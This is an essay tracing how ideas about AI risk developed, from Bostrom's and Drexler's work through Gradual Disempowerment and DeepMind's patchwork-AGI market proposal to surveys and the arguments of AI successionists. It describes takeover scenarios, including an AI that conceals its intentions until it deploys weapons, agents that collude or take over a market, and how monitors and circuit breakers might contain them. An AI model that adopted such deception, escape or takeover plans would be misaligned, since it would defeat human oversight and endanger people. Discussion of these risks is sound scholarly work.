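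### Borrowed parts

In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), Bostrom compared two estimates of the brain's computing power, Moravec's retina-based figure of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and his own figure of about 10<sup>17</sup>, based on counting synapses. He calculated that if computers kept improving at the usual rate, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

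Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the same kind of estimate in a 2020 draft report, but she asked when somebody could afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec had asked when people could afford a computer that could run one. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had put the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, using several methods that included a comparison with the retina. By that figure, a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra took this as a low estimate of what training might need. Her highest estimate, 10<sup>41</sup>, covered all the computation that nervous systems had done during evolution. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

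Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the single-agent account, rejected the whole method. In a 2021 essay on Cotra's report, he imagined an argument with the Moravec of 1988 and complained that people had been making the same mistake ever since. He thought brains and AI programs use computing power so differently that a figure for one can't give a date for the other. The field's forecasters had nonetheless taken up Moravec's estimates, which were easy to borrow because they don't depend on how many minds there will be.

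The single-agent account took up Drexler's molecular machines but gave them to an AI instead of the governments he had imagined owning them. In one scenario in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that hides its intentions until tiny factories all over the world start producing nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots. In 2022, Yudkowsky was still telling a version of his story about mail-order proteins. Both men kept Drexler's technology but dropped the danger that had worried him most, a dictator who no longer needs his people.

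AI safety research also took up brain emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much detail a computer model of a brain would need. They estimated that emulation would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second if simple model neurons are enough, 10<sup>22</sup> if the model must include each cell's electrical behaviour in detail, and 10<sup>25</sup> if it must also include the cell's chemistry. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then treats emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence. He thought designed AI would probably reach it first, and he warned that emulation research might help someone build a brain-like AI with inhuman goals before anyone could copy a real person.

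Bostrom gave Kurzweil's merger a few pages in the same chapter. He doubted that implants would produce superintelligence, because surgery is risky and a healthy person can already get most of the benefits from an external computer.

### Superhuman services

Drexler made the most detailed case within the field for no longer picturing superintelligence as a single agent. He had discussed AI safety with Minsky around 1990, and Minsky told him to write up his ideas. In his 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described his delay in doing so as "decades of procrastination". The Future of Humanity Institute published the resulting book-length report under the same title in 2019.

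Drexler (2019) gives the argument in a few short steps in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico.

1. AI systems come from research and development, and people use them to perform tasks.
2. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as choosing the layout of a neural network, and AI can automate these one at a time.
3. Each automated task speeds up the development of better AI, which can automate more tasks.
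4. The process leads towards a superhuman service for every task people want done, including the task of developing new services.

Drexler called the end point *comprehensive AI services*. The third step is recursive self-improvement, but it happens across a collection of tools, tests and research teams. No program in the collection has to rewrite itself or have the goal of becoming more intelligent. This process resembles the automated engineering in *Engines of Creation*.

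Drexler's favourite example of a service was translation. A superhuman translator might need to understand chemistry, history and human motives to translate every book well. Drexler saw no reason to call it an agent, despite its superhuman general knowledge, because it would take in one piece of text, return another and stop.

He thought people overlooked such systems because they use the word "intelligence" for two different things. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she can solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn could still solve them. Machine learning developers already separate the two, since they train a system first and put it to work afterwards. They could therefore use a very general learning method to produce a system that does one limited job.

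Drexler accepted that many services would be agents, such as self-driving cars, which have to plan and act. But he regarded agents as products of AI development, and thought they could be given limited tasks with limited time and resources. In his report, some services also help keep others safe by checking their work, and he argues that it would be fairly easy to prevent them from colluding.

Another service would predict what people would think of a proposed action. A planning system could consult it before acting and learn, for example, that people would strongly object to filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This is a useful answer to the worry that a superintelligence would have no common sense. But the predictor would also learn from examples, so it could go wrong in situations unlike any in its training, as Yudkowsky feared Hibbard's machine would.

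### Would agents outcompete services?

In the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. For example, a program that must wait for a person to approve every trade will lose money to one that trades by itself. He thought agents would also learn faster, since they could choose which experiments to run and which data to collect.

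When an audience member raised a similar objection in 2018, Drexler replied that agents are great, and that the question is what kind and for what scope. He doubted that learning everything is a single task, and asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. One possible reward is the satisfaction of whoever gives the orders, though Drexler could answer that such a system would still provide a collection of services.

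He also argued that people in power would not want to give it up. He chose warfare as a hard case. Fast AI systems could handle tactics, while a planning system offered commanders a choice of strategies with different effects on the enemy, civilians and international opinion. Strategy unfolds fairly slowly, so the commanders would have time to choose.

This seems right about generals and presidents who have time to think, but it is less convincing about people who have little power to lose. A fraudster might give an agent a bank account and tell it to make as much money as it can. A general who pauses to compare options may also lose to one who doesn't. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote that he thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

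The slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the objection affects the two parts differently. Developers will choose services without persuasion if services are the easiest way to build powerful AI. But if agents are more profitable, Drexler's model becomes advice that at least some developers will ignore.

Drexler also expected dangerous agents to appear, if at all, in a world that already had superhuman services. People could use these services to defend themselves, so the agents would have no decisive lead. This argument depends on the services coming first and on people using them for defence, just as his active shields depended on the right side developing assemblers first.

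Drexler's report warns that AI services could empower malicious people, produce addictive applications and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. When someone asked whether the big technology companies could be trusted to align AI, he said he worried more about whether the organisations had good goals. He had a similar fear about states in 1986.

Drexler has since returned to relations between states, and his *About the Author* page describes him as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy institute, where he studies the geopolitics of advanced AI. In "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" (2025), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he argued that animals want to survive because evolution selected survivors, whereas developers select AI systems for doing tasks well. By 2026 he was describing a "hypercapable" world, in which AI greatly increases people's capacity to design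 and build things, including more AI.

He also hopes that AI will help rivals trust each other through *structured transparency*, which means revealing particular facts while keeping others secret. An inspection system might confirm that a factory isn't making weapons without disclosing anything else. This would help with inspection, which Drexler had thought nearly hopeless in *Engines*. But both governments must still trust the system, and a government that expects to win outright may refuse inspections.

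### Losing control without a takeover

Drexler's AI services leave people in charge only as long as people insist on making the important decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would make this increasingly hard. A company that waits for human approval would lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country would face the same pressure from its rivals. Humans could therefore lose control even if no AI ever disobeyed an order.

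Their argument begins with why societies serve people as well as they do. People can vote, go on strike or stop buying a product, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, though less visibly, because economies and governments need them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't mistreat all of them.

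If AI does the work, companies and governments lose much of this reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That gives some hope for countries with strong institutions, though AI could replace citizens as workers, soldiers and civil servants, which oil never did in Norway.

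Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could go on harming people even if few humans believed in it.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy government to correct a failing economy could merely move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, as Moravec proposed, citizens depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer depends on them for taxes. It could then cut their payments or their rights without losing much. Moravec thought voters would keep the companies under control, and this argument is a good reason to ask how voters would keep the power to do so.

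"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live better than ever, but AI systems make nearly all the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

They discuss remedies such as taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to keep its people in control could fall behind, as Bostrom had argued about countries that tax joyless minds.

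Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism is reasonable because a society that is failing its workers and customers might also stop producing better chips. The argument for gradual loss of control therefore holds only if AI systems, or the companies that run them, keep buying from each other once most people have little to spend.

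### A general intelligence made of many programs

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind return to Drexler's collection of specialised systems but consider a danger he treated more briefly. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent.

In one example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first puts the results together. The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. With enough agents and a good way of finding the right one for each job, such a group might be able to do almost anything a person can.

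Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to develop this way because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs. General ability could emerge without anyone planning it, either slowly as agents acquired skills or suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. People could even be part of the patchwork without knowing it, by supplying a signature or physical labor. A laboratory that tests each agent separately might therefore miss a dangerous ability that only the group has.

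They propose to let agents trade inside a controlled market. Their earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), sorts such markets by whether people design them deliberately and how freely they connect to the human economy. In the newer plan, each agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking a risky job, it deposits money that it will lose if it behaves badly. Agents pay for the harm they do to others, so one that fills a shared database with repetitive text pays a higher fee than one that adds something new. If activity speeds up dangerously, automatic circuit breakers slow or stop the market. Monitors also look for groups of agents that are starting to act as a single powerful mind.

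Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge some difficulties with the plan. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every connection to it gives them a possible way out. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones. Whoever runs the market has great power over it, and a group of agents might take it over.

They nevertheless suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because overseers can watch the messages and payments that pass between them. This is the best part of the proposal, though it works only if overseers can understand what they see. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis and warns that checking every agent separately doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

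### Who gets the credit?

Both papers share several claims with the earlier writers, but they credit only some of them.

| Earlier claim | Later version | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: trained minds are cheap to copy, so they can quickly fill the workforce | Kulveit and colleagues: AI workers can multiply much faster than trained people | Cites *The Age of Em* |
| Hanson (1998): machines first raise wages, then push them down | Kulveit and colleagues: wages grow, then collapse before automation is complete | Cites recent economists, not Hanson's paper |
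| Drexler (1986): a state with machine workers and soldiers can do without its people | Kulveit and colleagues: a state that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to serve them | Doesn't cite Drexler |
| Drexler (2019): general ability can be spread over many specialised systems | Tomašev and colleagues: AGI may first appear as a patchwork | Cites Drexler's report |
| Miller and Drexler (1988): programs can buy skills and resources from each other | Tomašev and colleagues: agents can buy complementary skills in a market | Doesn't cite the 1988 paper |
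| Hanson (1994): people and new minds should share the same legal and financial institutions | Tomašev and colleagues: agents need identities, liability and insurance | Doesn't cite Hanson |

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Hanson's recent essays on *cultural drift*, his idea that societies can adopt harmful habits when nothing weeds them out. They thank Carl Shulman and side with him on a point he made to Hanson in 2008, that property might not protect people whose work nobody needed.

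Direct influence is clearest for *The Age of Em* and Drexler's 2019 report. The other ideas look more like they were rediscovered, which is mildly encouraging for them. Later work that doesn't cite the older ideas may have reached them independently. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, cite economists on taxes, fraud and financial crashes, and could easily have got from there to a market of agents. Moravec also wanted to break up oversized robot companies, but any competition lawyer might suggest the same.

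### What did researchers expect to go wrong?

By 2020 the single agent no longer dominated expectations among AI safety researchers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 (56 percent) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened, whereas earlier surveys had mostly covered how likely a catastrophe was.

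The options included a takeover by a superintelligence, as envisioned by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and two slower failures that Paul Christiano had described in 2019. In one, many AI systems gradually gain influence and then escape human control. In the other, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue what is easy to measure, such as reported profits, at the expense of what people want. The remaining options were war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

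No scenario came out clearly ahead. The researchers disagreed widely, and most had little confidence in their own answers (the median was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6). In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander compares the results with earlier surveys of AI experts and concludes that concerns have spread well beyond the superintelligence scenario.

The survey results are only a rough guide, and the organisers advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt". Some of the scenarios overlap, so a researcher who expected a war started by power-seeking AI systems could reasonably have chosen several answers. The survey is also six years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the same group.

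The closest later survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, asked a different question of a different and much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 73 percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same about AI worsening economic inequality. These answers show that many researchers now worry about Drexler's and Hanson's subjects, but not that they expect either to end in extinction.

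### The return of the mind children

Moravec's view that humanity should welcome its replacements has also returned, though mostly outside AI safety. Its best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec's description of intelligent machines as our progeny. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for expecting succession.

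1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity and can decide what it will do.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans enhanced by AI, and that people can choose to be proud of this. His first premise is open to doubt, since Bostrom's singleton is the kind of authority that Sutton thinks we lack. His fourth premise may be true, but the outcome could still be bad. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish and deceptive AI systems, so even someone who would welcome AI successors might not want the ones that win.

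Hanson moved closer to Moravec as well. In a 2023 article, "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", he argued that people fear AI partly because they think of it as a rival tribe, when they should think of it as descendants that inherit much of our culture. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, sets a stricter test for AI successors. He wants a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. He asks that it be conscious and able to keep discovering new kinds of value, which would exclude a universe of efficient but unconscious computation.

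In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to explain why such views spread. He argued that believing AI may replace us is painful, especially for people who are building it. An ideology that calls the replacement noble or inevitable relieves that discomfort, so it can spread whether or not its arguments are good. This is a reason to check the arguments with particular care, though it doesn't refute Sutton, since a comforting belief can be true.

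In "Should the Future Be Human?" (2024), Alexander was willing to see some kinds of AI as worthy heirs, but only if they were conscious, remained separate individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. He saw no guarantee that AI would have any of these qualities by default. Someone who accepts Moravec's hope on those terms shares Yudkowsky's practical problem of finding out how to give a machine the right values before it takes over.
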